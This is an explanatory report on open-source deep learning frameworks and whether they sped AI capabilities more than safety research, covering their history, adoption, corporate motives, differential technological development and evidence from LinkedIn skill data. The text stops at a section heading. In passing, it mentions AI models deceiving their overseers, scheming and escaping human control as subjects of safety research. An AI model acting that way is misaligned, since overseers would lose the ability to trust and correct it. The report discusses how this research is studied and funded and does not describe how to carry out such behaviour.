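# Open-Source Deep Learning Frameworks and Their Effects on AI Capabilities and Safety Research

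## What is a deep learning framework, and how did open ones come to dominate?

A deep learning framework is software for defining, training and running neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The best-known frameworks are Theano, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX. All are open source, so anyone may use the code for free, read it and alter it. University groups wrote the first frameworks, and Google and Facebook (now Meta) wrote the ones that most researchers use today. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell interviewed 23 machine learning practitioners, all of whom called open-source tools a crucial part of their work.

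A student copying a known image classifier, a company building the strongest language model in the world, and a researcher studying what goes on inside such a model can all use the same free tools. It is therefore unclear whether the tools have done most to spread the ability to build systems that already exist somewhere (capability diffusion), to improve what the best system anywhere can do (frontier advance), or to speed up safety research, meaning work on understanding, aligning, testing or securing AI systems. No known study measures the frameworks' effects on capabilities and safety together, so any answer has to combine separate pieces of evidence. The first is the software's design and history, which show what labour the frameworks removed, how quickly researchers adopted them and who paid for them, but not what people did with the time they saved.

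### What researchers once wrote by hand

Training a model requires derivatives, which show whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and by how much. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) describe how researchers used to work out a new model's derivatives on paper, type the formulas into a program, and pass them to a standard optimisation procedure. This was slow and prone to error. Researchers also had to redo some of the algebra each time they changed the model, which must have discouraged experimentation.

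The available shortcuts scaled badly. One was to nudge a single weight, rerun the whole calculation and see how much the error changed, but a network with a million weights would need about a million extra runs for each training step. Another was to derive the formulas with a computer algebra program, but these formulas tend to get long. Baydin and colleagues illustrate this by taking the short expression 4x(1 − x) and feeding its output back into it. After three applications, the derivative has eight terms even when simplified, with powers of x up to the seventh.

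Researchers also had to write code for graphics processors, or GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Their appeal was clear by 2012. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) describes one group that achieved leading results in image classification using 16,000 ordinary processor cores for three days, and another that achieved leading results on a different task using two GPUs for six days. But a GPU needs its own low-level routines, and programmers had to write code to move data on and off the chip. Theano generated the GPU code automatically, so a user could switch from an ordinary processor to a GPU by changing one setting. Later frameworks used cuDNN, a library of ready-made routines from the chip maker NVIDIA. A newer version of cuDNN ran several popular image models two to four times as fast as an older one, and framework users could get this speedup without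 writing any GPU code.

Data handling also took time. A training program must read examples from disk, shuffle them, group them into batches and deliver them fast enough to keep the processor busy. In PyTorch, the user writes two short functions, one that returns the number of examples and one that fetches the example at a given position. The library handles the shuffling, batching and delivery.

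This labour fell on experts as well as beginners. Google's first internal system, DistBelief, spread training over many machines, with a set of servers holding the shared weights. A Google researcher who wanted to test a new optimisation method had to modify the server code, which was written in C++, a fast but demanding language. Abadi and colleagues write that most of the system's users were accustomed to higher-level languages such as Python and Lua, and found the server code a barrier. Demand for easier tools therefore came from one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world as well as from newcomers, and ease of use had benefits beyond helping the technology spread.

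### Automatic differentiation on one example

A framework's main function is automatic differentiation, which means the software computes how much each number in a calculation affects the result. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts wx for an input x. Training tries to reduce the loss, a measure of error, which here is (wx − y)², where y is the correct answer. If w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5, the prediction is 6, which is too high by 1, and the loss is 1.

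The software breaks this calculation into elementary operations and stores the result of each. It then works backward from the loss to the weight, using the chain rule to multiply by each operation's derivative in turn. In the table, the values run down the middle column and the derivatives run up the right-hand column.

| Quantity | Value | Derivative of the loss with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
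| w | 2 | 2 × x = 6 |
| p = wx | 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| e = p − y | 1 | 2e = 2 |
| loss = e² | 1 | 1 |

The derivative of the loss with respect to w is 6. Because it is positive, raising w would raise the loss, so the training program should lower w. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × 6 = 1.94. The prediction falls to 5.82 and the loss to 0.82² = 0.6724. The next derivative is 4.92, and further steps move w towards 5/3, where the prediction is exactly right.

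Readers can check the 6 by hand with the formula 2(wx − y)x. Nudging w to 2.001 gives nearly the same answer, since the loss there is 1.006009, which implies a slope of 6.009. The two methods work about equally well for one weight. With millions of weights, the backward pass is better because a single pass gives the derivatives for all of them, using only a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model once. The same pass can also give the derivative with respect to the input, which is 4 here.

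Specialists call this the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. Backpropagation, the method that has trained neural networks since the 1980s, is a special case of it, and Baydin and colleagues remark that machine learning researchers and specialists in automatic differentiation long worked in ignorance of each other, sometimes rediscovering each other's results. What the general technique adds is freedom in how one writes the model. The software follows whatever operations the program actually performs, so the program may contain loops, branches and calls to other functions, and the derivatives still come out right. (In strict usage Theano does symbolic differentiation, because it builds an expression for the derivative before any numbers arrive. For the person using it the benefit is much the same: change the model, and the new derivatives follow without any algebra.)

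### Graphs fixed in advance and code that runs line by line

Frameworks differ in when they do the calculation. In Theano, a line of code that multiplies w by x adds a node to a graph, a diagram of the calculation held in memory, instead of computing the product immediately. Once the graph is complete, the user asks Theano to compile it. Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) explain in *Theano* that the compiler copies the relevant part of the graph and rewrites it, removing duplicate work, fusing neighbouring operations and replacing numerically fragile expressions with stable ones. It then generates C++ or GPU code and returns a function that the user can call with numbers. TensorFlow began with a similar scheme, to which its designers added weights that could change inside the graph and ways to divide one graph among many machines.

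Having the whole calculation beforehand lets the software make it faster, but the user loses flexibility. A Theano graph has no cycles, and its structure cannot depend on the data, so even a loop over a sentence of unknown length is awkward to express. Theano handled loops with a special operation named Scan, which packs an entire loop into one node with a smaller graph inside. Compiling could also be slow. Al-Rfou and colleagues report that improvements to Scan sometimes cut the compilation time of nested loops from hours to minutes.

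PyTorch runs each line of code as Python reaches it, so results can be printed immediately. It records operations as they happen, then works backward through the record to compute derivatives. Each run creates a new record, so the model can perform different operations for each example. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, credit the earlier frameworks Chainer and DyNet with pioneering this style for writing models. Their own contribution was to extend it to the whole workflow and make it fast. One of their examples is generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake examples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Training involves two models and two losses that depend on both, which is awkward to set up in a rigid interface but takes about a dozen lines in PyTorch. Researchers can also use ordinary debugging tools and inspect any intermediate value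 to see how a model arrives at its output.

The usual objection to running code line by line was that Python is slow. PyTorch largely gets round this by letting Python queue work for the GPU and run ahead while the GPU computes. Paszke and colleagues found PyTorch within 17 per cent of the fastest framework on each of six benchmark models. On ResNet-50, a widely used image network, it processed 212 images a second, against 219 for Chainer and 200 for TensorFlow. Its worst relative result was on MobileNet, with 463 against 557 for the Chinese framework PaddlePaddle. PyTorch's developers ran these tests themselves, on a single workstation. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) collects outside comparisons, which are mixed but do not contradict these results. One from 2019 found TensorFlow faster on small images and PyTorch faster on large ones, and another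 from 2022 found PyTorch's training time about a quarter shorter. Most frameworks use the same NVIDIA libraries for the heavy arithmetic, so large gaps would be surprising.

Because the frameworks were about equally fast, convenience could decide which one people used. Several of the practitioners Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell interviewed said they moved to PyTorch because they had found TensorFlow's graphs counter-intuitive and hard to learn. The two researchers also argue that line-by-line code led people to designs that had been "unimaginable" with graphs, such as Tree-LSTMs, networks whose shape follows the grammatical structure of a sentence. That word is probably too strong, since Scan could express loops, if clumsily. The 23 interviews can show why people switched, but not how many did. But Google evidently also concluded that its users found graphs difficult, since TensorFlow 2,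 released in 2019, adopted the line-by-line style.

### From Theano to PyTorch

Free software for neural networks is older than the deep learning boom. Torch dates from 2002, when Ronan Collobert, Samy Bengio and Johnny Mariéthoz described it in a technical report from Idiap, a Swiss research institute. Torch7, a version rewritten for the Lua language, followed in 2011. Work on Theano began in 2008 at the Université de Montréal. By May 2016, about 250 developers had contributed to it, and users had downloaded its packages about 38,000 times in a month. One contributor was Paul Christiano, who later helped pioneer training AI from human feedback. Other groups built simpler packages on top of Theano, and Keras became the best known. Caffe, from 2014, let users describe an image-recognition network in a declarative format and train it quickly on a GPU.

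For some years, universities had deep learning tools that anyone could use, but Google, one of the strongest industrial laboratories, used an internal one called DistBelief. Google developed it in 2011 and used it to train networks on thousands of processor cores for tasks such as speech recognition and image search. In *TensorFlow*, the post announcing its successor, Dean and Monga (2015) acknowledged that DistBelief was hard to configure, suited only neural networks, and was so tied to Google's internal systems that sharing research code with outsiders was almost impossible.

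Google released TensorFlow on 9 November 2015 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and researchers have since tried to measure the launch's effect on skills and the value of firms. After a year, Stone (2016), in *Celebrating TensorFlow's First Year*, counted more than 480 direct contributors, including students, independent programmers and engineers at other large companies, and called TensorFlow the most popular machine learning project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. But Theano, Torch and Caffe were already free to use before the release. If Google had kept TensorFlow private, people would still have had free frameworks, though somewhat worse ones. Estimates of this one launch's effect therefore don't measure the effect of open frameworks as a whole, which may well be larger.

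Facebook responded with PyTorch. Some accounts date its opening to October 2016, but its developers date the first release to January 2017. Google followed in 2018 with JAX, which brings automatic differentiation to code in the style of NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays. Theano's development had ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023). Chainer and Microsoft's CNTK, both serious contenders in the mid-2010s, also lost ground. By 2022, practitioners in the West had settled on three frameworks, all from Google or Facebook.

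In September 2022 Meta gave up sole ownership of PyTorch. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) described the framework's move to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. By then contributors had built more than 150,000 projects on PyTorch, and Meta promised to keep investing in it. The foundation has since taken in other software. In October 2026 the PyTorch Foundation's *Announcements* (2026) listed among its projects vLLM, which runs trained language models efficiently, and DeepSpeed, which helps train very large ones.

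### How widely researchers use each framework

The early figures are counts of papers that mention a framework. Paszke and colleagues found that 296 papers submitted to the 2019 edition of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, mentioned PyTorch, about two years after its release. Papers with Code, a website that matched research papers to their public code, provides a firmer measure. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell cite its figures for June 2022, when PyTorch accounted for 62 per cent of public paper implementations, TensorFlow for 7 per cent and JAX for 1 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent used something else or fell outside the classification. They suspected that the JAX figure was too low, because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had publicly adopted JAX by then.

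Those shares are now dated, and later counts use a different base. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* cites Papers with Code for a PyTorch share of about 80 per cent in 2023, but only among papers at NeurIPS, another leading conference, that named a framework. Leaving out the unclassified papers is enough to raise the percentage. In the 2022 figures, it would raise PyTorch's share from 62 to 89 per cent, because the three named frameworks together accounted for only 70 per cent of the total. The 2022 and 2023 figures therefore can't be used to tell whether PyTorch's share rose or fell.

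PyTorch also leads outside research papers, but its lead among practitioners is more recent and far narrower than its lead among researchers. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows that in code on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, PyTorch has been overtaking TensorFlow only since late 2023, and TensorFlow is still ahead across all years combined. In *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), a survey of 135 people who run machine learning systems in practice, 35 per cent mainly used PyTorch or one of two libraries built on it, just ahead of scikit-learn, a library for older statistical methods.

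Each framework's share of public code is also becoming a less reliable guide to what researchers use. *Position* (2026), a study of papers accepted at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, found that the proportion releasing code fell at all five in 2025 after years of growth, and that the decline began in 2023 at two of them. Researchers who keep their code private may use different tools from those who publish it, for example at companies with in-house systems, and public code would not show the difference.

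### Why companies gave the software away

TensorFlow and PyTorch were expensive to build, but their owners give them away for free. Google's *TensorFlow* announcement for the general public said the release would let researchers, engineers and hobbyists exchange ideas faster "through working code rather than just research papers", which would speed up research for everyone. Google also stood to benefit, since its own researchers had been unable to share their DistBelief code. In November 2015, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the release "part of a platform ploy" to draw developers and new employees to Google's technology (quoted in Wired Campus' *What Google's New Open-Source Software Means for Artificial-Intelligence Research*, 2019).

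Hiring is the best-documented commercial motive. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell found several major contributors who started as users and later took jobs at the company behind the project. A firm also saves on training when universities teach its framework, because recruits already know how to use it.

Influence over standards is harder to measure. Whoever runs a framework decides which chips it supports first and what its default settings are, and these choices affect other companies' markets. In 2015 Gary Bradski, the president of the computer-vision project OpenCV, asked whether outsiders would have any say over TensorFlow or whether Google would control the official version by fiat. Rivals seem to have decided that it was better to take part. *Towards Understanding Open and Coopetitive Platform Ecosystems*, a 2025 case study of who edited TensorFlow's code each year, shows that Microsoft,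 Huawei, IBM and Intel joined in 2016. NVIDIA began contributing heavily in 2017, when it was tuning its GPUs for TensorFlow users. The study concludes that firms often have to help build a competitor's platform to protect sales of their own products.

The same logic applies to Google. Free software increases demand for whatever people need to use it, and deep learning mainly needs computing power, which Google rents out. The case study accepts that Google lost intellectual property through the release but argues that higher demand for complementary products could make up for it. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell think it plausible that TensorFlow's popularity brought many users to Colab, Google's service for running code on its machines. Neither work estimates the size of the benefit. The case study relies on public commentary and on logs of code changes. The logs record who contributed and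 when, but the reasons have to be inferred.

The companies also hoped for improvements from outside, and they got some. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that Meta benefits from what others add to PyTorch. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measured who contributed to TensorFlow, and to PyTorch before its move to the foundation. In both projects, the host company made about 80 per cent of the commits (recorded changes to the code) and outside companies made about 20 per cent. The outside share may understate what Google and Meta gained, because some of that work adapted the software to particular chips, which the chips' makers are well placed to do.

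Progress in AI appears in these accounts as a reason for release, but safety research does not. PyTorch co-creator Soumith Chintala, asked why Facebook paid for the framework, said that the company's research laboratory had a single aim, "to solve AI", and that this meant equipping other people to work on the problem. Such motives help explain where the money went, but a tool built to advance AI may serve people who want to make it safe just as well.

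The money also affected which research became easy. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular open tool for automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions and has little to do with neural networks. PyTorch users can usually solve a problem with one web search, whereas Fast Downward took some skill to install, and web searches for most of the faults they looked up turned up nothing. They also found more than 15,000 job advertisements on Indeed that mentioned deep learning, compared with 40 for probabilistic programming and 8 for automated planning. Good tools attract researchers, whose results attract companies, which then pay for better tools. Deep learning may still have earned its lead on merit, but Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to tell how the other branches would have fared with the same support.

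## What would it mean to speed capabilities more than safety?

Suppose open frameworks halved the work in every neural network experiment. Capability and safety researchers would both get more done. One could truthfully say that safety had gained more than capabilities, less, or the same, depending on where one draws the boundaries of the two fields and how one compares fields of very different size.

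### Spreading a capability and extending it

AI capabilities tend to spread to more people at the same time as the frontier advances. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why with a simple model of the falling price of training, and much of the argument also applies to software. It writes a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing and f improves as chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. When f improves, a given performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train something better still, so they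 usually stay ahead while others reach their earlier level. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost nothing left to gain on that task.

Frameworks save more labour than computing, which probably shifts their effect further towards spreading capabilities rather than advancing the frontier. A company with enough engineers can write its own framework, as Google did with DistBelief, but a graduate student generally can't. Even Google's researchers wanted easier tools, though, so frontier research must have benefited somewhat too.

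Advancing the frontier brings forward the day when somebody first builds a dangerous system. Diffusion shortens the time between that day and the day when many people can build one, and Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on the length of that interval. A tool that did not advance the frontier could therefore still do harm by speeding diffusion.

### Where safety research begins and ends

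Safety research has no agreed boundary. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad one that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This covers bias, privacy and misinformation as well as the possibility of systems escaping human control. The paper argues against reserving the word "safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems, partly because a field's boundary affects whom politicians and the public treat as its experts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reaches a similar view after reviewing 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group of those papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example in classifiers that do badly when some training labels are wrong.

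In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) deliberately defines safety research narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks, because this matches the definition in leading AI companies' safety policies. This excludes robustness work on ordinary models. Under this definition, safety made up 6.4 per cent of papers at ten conferences in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition and a different set of conferences, and finds about 12 per cent.

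The broad definition counts some capability work as safety. For example, a classifier that copes with bad labels is also a better classifier, so a company would want one even if it weren't thinking about safety. The narrow definition may leave out methods that turn out to matter later. Nobody can tell from a paper's title whether a fix for present-day systems will generalise to more powerful ones. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI risks to humanity's survival, points out that such fixes can help with more powerful systems if they generalise, and can create a false sense of security if they don't.

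The definition also affects how much safety research appears to gain from better software. Robustness and interpretability researchers spend much of their time running experiments on trained networks, while people who work on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would behave, mostly do not. Silva's narrow set has 761 papers on interpretability and 37 on agent foundations, so experimental work dominates even there.

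### A worked example

One can compare the two fields by the number of papers or people each has added, by their growth rates, or by the safety share, meaning safety papers as a percentage of all papers in the set. A small model shows how these come apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Let the yearly output of field i be

A_i · c^(−e_i)

where c is the cost of an experiment, set to 1 at the start, and A_i stands for everything else that affects output, such as funding and the number of researchers. The exponent e_i measures how strongly the field responds to cost. If e is 0, cheaper experiments change nothing. If e is 1, halving the cost doubles the output, and if e is 2, halving the cost quadruples it. Start with 1,000 capability papers and 10 safety papers a year, and halve the cost.

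| | Before | After, both e = 1 | After, capabilities e = 1, safety e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability papers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Safety papers | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Papers added (capability, safety) | | 1,000 and 10 | 1,000 and 30 |
| Growth (capability, safety) | | 100% and 100% | 100% and 300% |
| Safety share | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1.96% |
| Gap | 990 | 1,980 | 1,960 |

When both fields respond equally, they grow at the same rate and safety's share of papers doesn't change, but capabilities research gains a hundred times as many papers as safety. When safety responds more strongly, it grows three times as fast as capabilities and its share roughly doubles, but the gap in the number of papers still almost doubles.

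The gap widens because the fields started so far apart. For the gap to stay at 990 papers after a single halving of cost, safety output would have to rise 101-fold, to 1,010 papers, which requires an e of about 6.7. Any tool that helps both fields will therefore almost inevitably widen the gap, so a wider gap is very weak evidence of which field the tool favoured.

The model fails when the cost falls far enough. With safety's e at 2, the gap widens until the cost has fallen fiftyfold, then narrows and closes when it has fallen a hundredfold. After a 200-fold fall, about the size of the ImageNet one, there would be 400,000 safety papers a year against 200,000 on capabilities, which is absurd. A field runs short of people and ideas long before that, so e cannot stay constant. A changes too, because good tools and well-paid jobs may draw people into capability work who would otherwise have studied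 safety, and an alarming new system may move people from capabilities to safety.

### The ratio, the gap and the time left

How safety work gets used determines whether the ratio of safety to capability work or the gap between them matters for risk. If every new system needs its own tests and repairs, the safety workload rises with capability output, so the ratio is a fair guide to whether safety researchers are keeping up. The gap would matter if each capability paper created one problem and each safety paper solved one, because it would then equal the number of unsolved problems added each year. But there is no good reason to believe that papers create and solve problems at those rates.

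Perhaps instead a fixed amount of safety work must be finished before the first dangerous system appears. Say that system is 30,000 capability papers away, or 30 years at the original rate. Safety researchers would publish 300 papers in that time. If the cost halves and both fields double their output, the system arrives in 15 years, and safety researchers, now publishing 20 papers a year, again publish 300. If safety's e is 2, its output quadruples and they publish 600. In this case, the amount of safety work finished in time depends on the ratio of safety output to capability output, not on the gap between them.

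That result assumes that twice as many papers a year are as good as twice as many years, which is often false. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra research effort helps only to the extent that people can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. If part of safety research is a chain of discoveries that takes 20 years no matter how many people work on it, a 30-year wait is long enough to complete it and a 15-year wait isn't, even if researchers write 600 papers in that time.

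The calculation also assumes that every capability paper brings the dangerous system closer. If the additional 1,000 papers a year only apply known methods to new data, the system's arrival date barely changes. Safety researchers then publish 20 papers a year for nearly the full 30 years, close to 600 in all, even though the share and the gap are the same as when the wait fell to 15 years. This is the main reason to distinguish diffusion from frontier advance.

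Some years may also matter more than others for safety research. One commenter on the forum post *A note about differential technological development* thinks the crucial period starts when researchers understand roughly how to build general AI and ends when AI reaches strong superintelligence, far beyond human ability. The commenter suggests that this period might last longer if existing systems stay close to what is technically possible. On that view, good tools could even help safety, because less untapped potential would build up to be released in a sudden jump. This is one person's guess, but it conflicts with the assumption that faster progress at any stage takes the same amount of time away from safety research.

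Late years may also be more productive because safety researchers sometimes have to wait for capable systems to study. They can't observe how a model deceives its overseers until a model can do so. Research on scalable oversight, or supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor, needs such a system or a convincing stand-in. Weaker models may give little warning of new abilities because, as Pilz and colleagues note, particular abilities can appear abruptly even though measured performance improves continuously.

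AI companies often cite this dependence as a reason to build better systems. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) accepts this argument for aligning a company's own systems. But he thinks building better systems is likely to be destabilising, because the same progress leads to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned. The disagreement is about how much safety researchers learn from each advance and how much of the remaining time it uses up.

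### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others, and called this differential technological development. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them.

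Sandbrink and co-authors turned the idea into a principle for funders and regulators in a working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022). The principle requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues judged that both are sometimes possible in a peer-reviewed version, renamed *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). According to *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a later variant by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, known as def/acc, puts more weight on speeding up defence than on slowing attack. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, considers the principle's application to AI very clear. Powerful AI that arrived before any method of making it safe would probably be disastrous, so the method should come first.

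The weak point of favoring protective technologies is that it is hard to tell which ones they are. Nielsen reports the objection that a missile shield, though it looks defensive, could make its owner more willing to strike first by weakening the threat of retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies worth having early included superintelligence, because it would help against other dangers, but Nielsen doubts that many people would include it today. Experts can also misjudge a technology when they have strong reasons to examine it carefully, as Soviet military censors did in the 1960s when they let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber.

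Sandberg concedes that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. Deep learning frameworks are a clear example. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people rarely know enough about a technology when they could influence it most. Google could have kept TensorFlow private in 2015, but hardly anyone could have predicted how that would affect interpretability. The 2022 working paper argues that the principle can still be useful late in a harmful technology's spread.

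Nielsen's objection is more political. He argues that the idea assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which shifts power towards technologists. He also thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly, since a ban, like a lock, is still worth having even if it won't stop someone determined. He adds that markets supply safety well when the danger is obvious and falls on the customer, as with the crashes of early jet airliners, but badly when the harm is delayed or falls on outsiders, so in those cases someone has to fund safety deliberately. Sandberg is more hopeful about this, because a protective project needs only one willing funder, even if all the others misjudge it. Free frameworks reduce the cost of such a project.

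Bostrom's "neutral" category fits frameworks poorly. A framework that doubled the output of both capabilities and safety research would keep their balance the same but might still halve the time left for work that must be done in sequence.

### The missing comparison

The effect of open frameworks on each field is the field's output with open release minus what it would have been without open release. Only the first can be observed, and the second depends on which alternative is considered. Without TensorFlow and PyTorch, researchers would still have had the older free frameworks. A world with no free framework at all would have differed far more from the real one. In either case, a full answer needs separate estimates for diffusion, the frontier and safety research.

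A common defence of capability work is that it makes little difference if others would soon have done the same. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Paul Christiano making a similar point about training models from human feedback, and replies that the downsides are much higher than they may appear. The defence has some force for frameworks, because there were many rivals, but it applies to safety as well as capabilities. If another free framework would have come along anyway, safety researchers would have had it too, so one can't discount the frameworks' contribution to capabilities while crediting them with all of safety's gain.

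Even if we knew exactly how many papers would have been published without open-source frameworks, paper counts would be a weak measure of progress. When experiments get easier to run, researchers may publish more papers with less in each. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review misses much company research, many preprints (papers posted before peer review) and the online forums where parts of the safety community discuss their work. Companies also keep some capability advances unpublished, so the missing work doesn't necessarily bias the comparison toward either side. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva identified from 2020 to 2025, only 28 were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Either the field neglects the dangers it most often cites or that work appears outside conferences, and we can't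 tell which from the count. Paper counts also treat frontier results and reproductions alike, so a thousand extra capability papers could bring a dangerous system years closer or have no effect on when it arrives.

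## Did open frameworks bring more people into deep learning?

Open frameworks very probably brought more people into deep learning, though nobody has counted how many. The best evidence is that employees of public companies began adding AI skills to their LinkedIn profiles much faster after Google released TensorFlow in November 2015. This is evidence of diffusion, since these people were learning to do what experts could already do. Employment records can't show whether the newcomers went on to do research, or what they researched.

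### TensorFlow's launch as a natural experiment

Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, examined whether employers profit when their workers acquire AI skills. Comparing companies directly is misleading because a valuable company can afford to hire more AI staff. In Rock's data, doubling a company's AI skills was associated with about $480 million in extra market value. After he controlled for the company's value a quarter earlier, the estimate fell to $185 million and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

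Rock needed an event that made AI skills easier to acquire for reasons unrelated to any particular company's performance. Google's release of TensorFlow came close. Few people expected Google to give away software so central to its business, so other companies had no reason to hire for it in advance, and investors had no reason to adjust share prices. Theano, Caffe and Torch were already free, but Rock considers TensorFlow to have been simpler and more stable than any of them at the time. It also ran on anything from a phone to a large system with many GPUs. Rock left Google out of the analysis because it knew about the release beforehand.

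The timing of TensorFlow's release is informative because it was a surprise, but anyone could download the software on the same day, so there is no group of workers without access to compare against. Rock therefore compares companies whose employees already listed AI skills, which stood to gain if such skills became plentiful, with companies whose employees listed none. His difference-in-differences estimates measure how the launch changed the value of the first group relative to the second. His evidence for the launch's effect on how many people learned deep learning is limited to totals before and after, with no comparison group.

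The data come from LinkedIn and include over 180 million job records and 52 million skill records. LinkedIn recognises about 35,000 skills and clusters those that tend to appear on the same profiles. One cluster is artificial intelligence, which includes deep learning. Rock counted the skills that each public company's employees had listed by each quarter from 2014 to 2017, then matched the counts to the company's financial accounts. At the end of 2015, fewer than half of the companies had any AI skills on record.

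### Why easier tools should draw people in

Rock models a worker who must decide whether a new skill is worth learning. In his version, learning costs 1/θ, where θ is the worker's ability, so abler people learn more cheaply. Writing the cost as k/θ instead makes the role of software explicit, because better tools lower k for everyone. If w1 is the wage with the skill and w0 the wage without it, a worker learns when

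w1 − w0 > k/θ

which means that everyone whose ability exceeds this threshold learns:

θ* = k/(w1 − w0)

Suppose the skill raises the wage by 0.5. When k is 1, the threshold is 2, and halving k lowers the threshold to 1. This brings in people with abilities between 1 and 2. In the model, "ability" means only how easily someone picks up this one skill, so the newcomers might be excellent biologists who have never written C++.

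The number of these people depends on how ability varies. Rock suggests that ability might follow a lognormal distribution, in which most people are near the low end and a few are far above the rest. The table assumes a median ability of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm of ability. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | k | Wage premium | Threshold θ* | Share of workers who learn |
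|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 24% |
| Easier tools | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Easier tools, and newcomers push pay down | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 41% |
| Old tools, higher pay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Newcomers compete for jobs, so pay should fall somewhat and discourage some of the extra people from entering the field. Lower pay can't discourage all of them, because pay wouldn't fall without extra workers.

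The bottom row makes it very hard to credit the frameworks with bringing people in, because doubling the pay premium brings in exactly as many people as halving the difficulty. Employers did want more of these workers. Rock cites figures showing that machine learning's share of job advertisements rose from 0.1 per cent in 2013 to 0.5 per cent in 2020. Detailed pay data could help separate the two explanations, since easier tools should lower the premium and stronger demand should raise it, but Rock had none.

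### More AI skills on LinkedIn

Additions of deep learning skills to LinkedIn profiles began to rise rapidly in late 2015, according to Rock, who doesn't give a growth rate. He also reports that TensorFlow almost immediately overtook the established library scikit-learn in GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Google searches for "deep learning" and for TensorFlow rose over the same period.

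These other signs are weaker than they look. Searches for TensorFlow were bound to jump on the day Google announced it, and awarding a star takes one click and no knowledge of neural networks. The LinkedIn records are better evidence because a false claim on a profile can embarrass its owner in an interview. But they may overstate the number of newcomers, because one engineer may list several AI skills, and the model predicts that people who already know some machine learning will learn more when learning takes less effort. Some additions may also involve no learning. Someone who had trained networks in Theano for years might first have listed deep learning in 2016, when recruiters had begun to look for it.

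Rock's totals also cover only employees of public companies, so they leave out many of the people who matter most for research, including students, university staff and the founders of start-ups. Coverage is best for occupations such as software engineering, and people looking for work have the strongest reasons to keep their profiles up to date. The rise is therefore good evidence that deep learning spread among corporate engineers, but only indirect evidence about its spread in laboratories.

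Timing is the other weakness. Rock allows that a similar shock at about the same time might have caused the increase, and several other developments could have added to it. OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015, and the following March the DeepMind program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which drew enormous publicity. Cloud computing was also getting cheaper, so newcomers no longer had to buy a powerful machine. Rock replies that his argument about company value only requires that AI skills became easier to acquire around that time, whatever the reason. That is a fair defence of his study, but it leaves open how much of the increase came from open frameworks.

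A stronger test would compare people who got easy access at different times. For example, TensorFlow supported Python and C++ at launch, and support for R, a language popular with statisticians, came later. If R users took up deep learning more slowly than similar Python users and then caught up once R support arrived, publicity could hardly explain the pattern. The comparison would probably understate the effect of easy access, because some R users would have learned Python in the meantime.

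### What the launch did to company values

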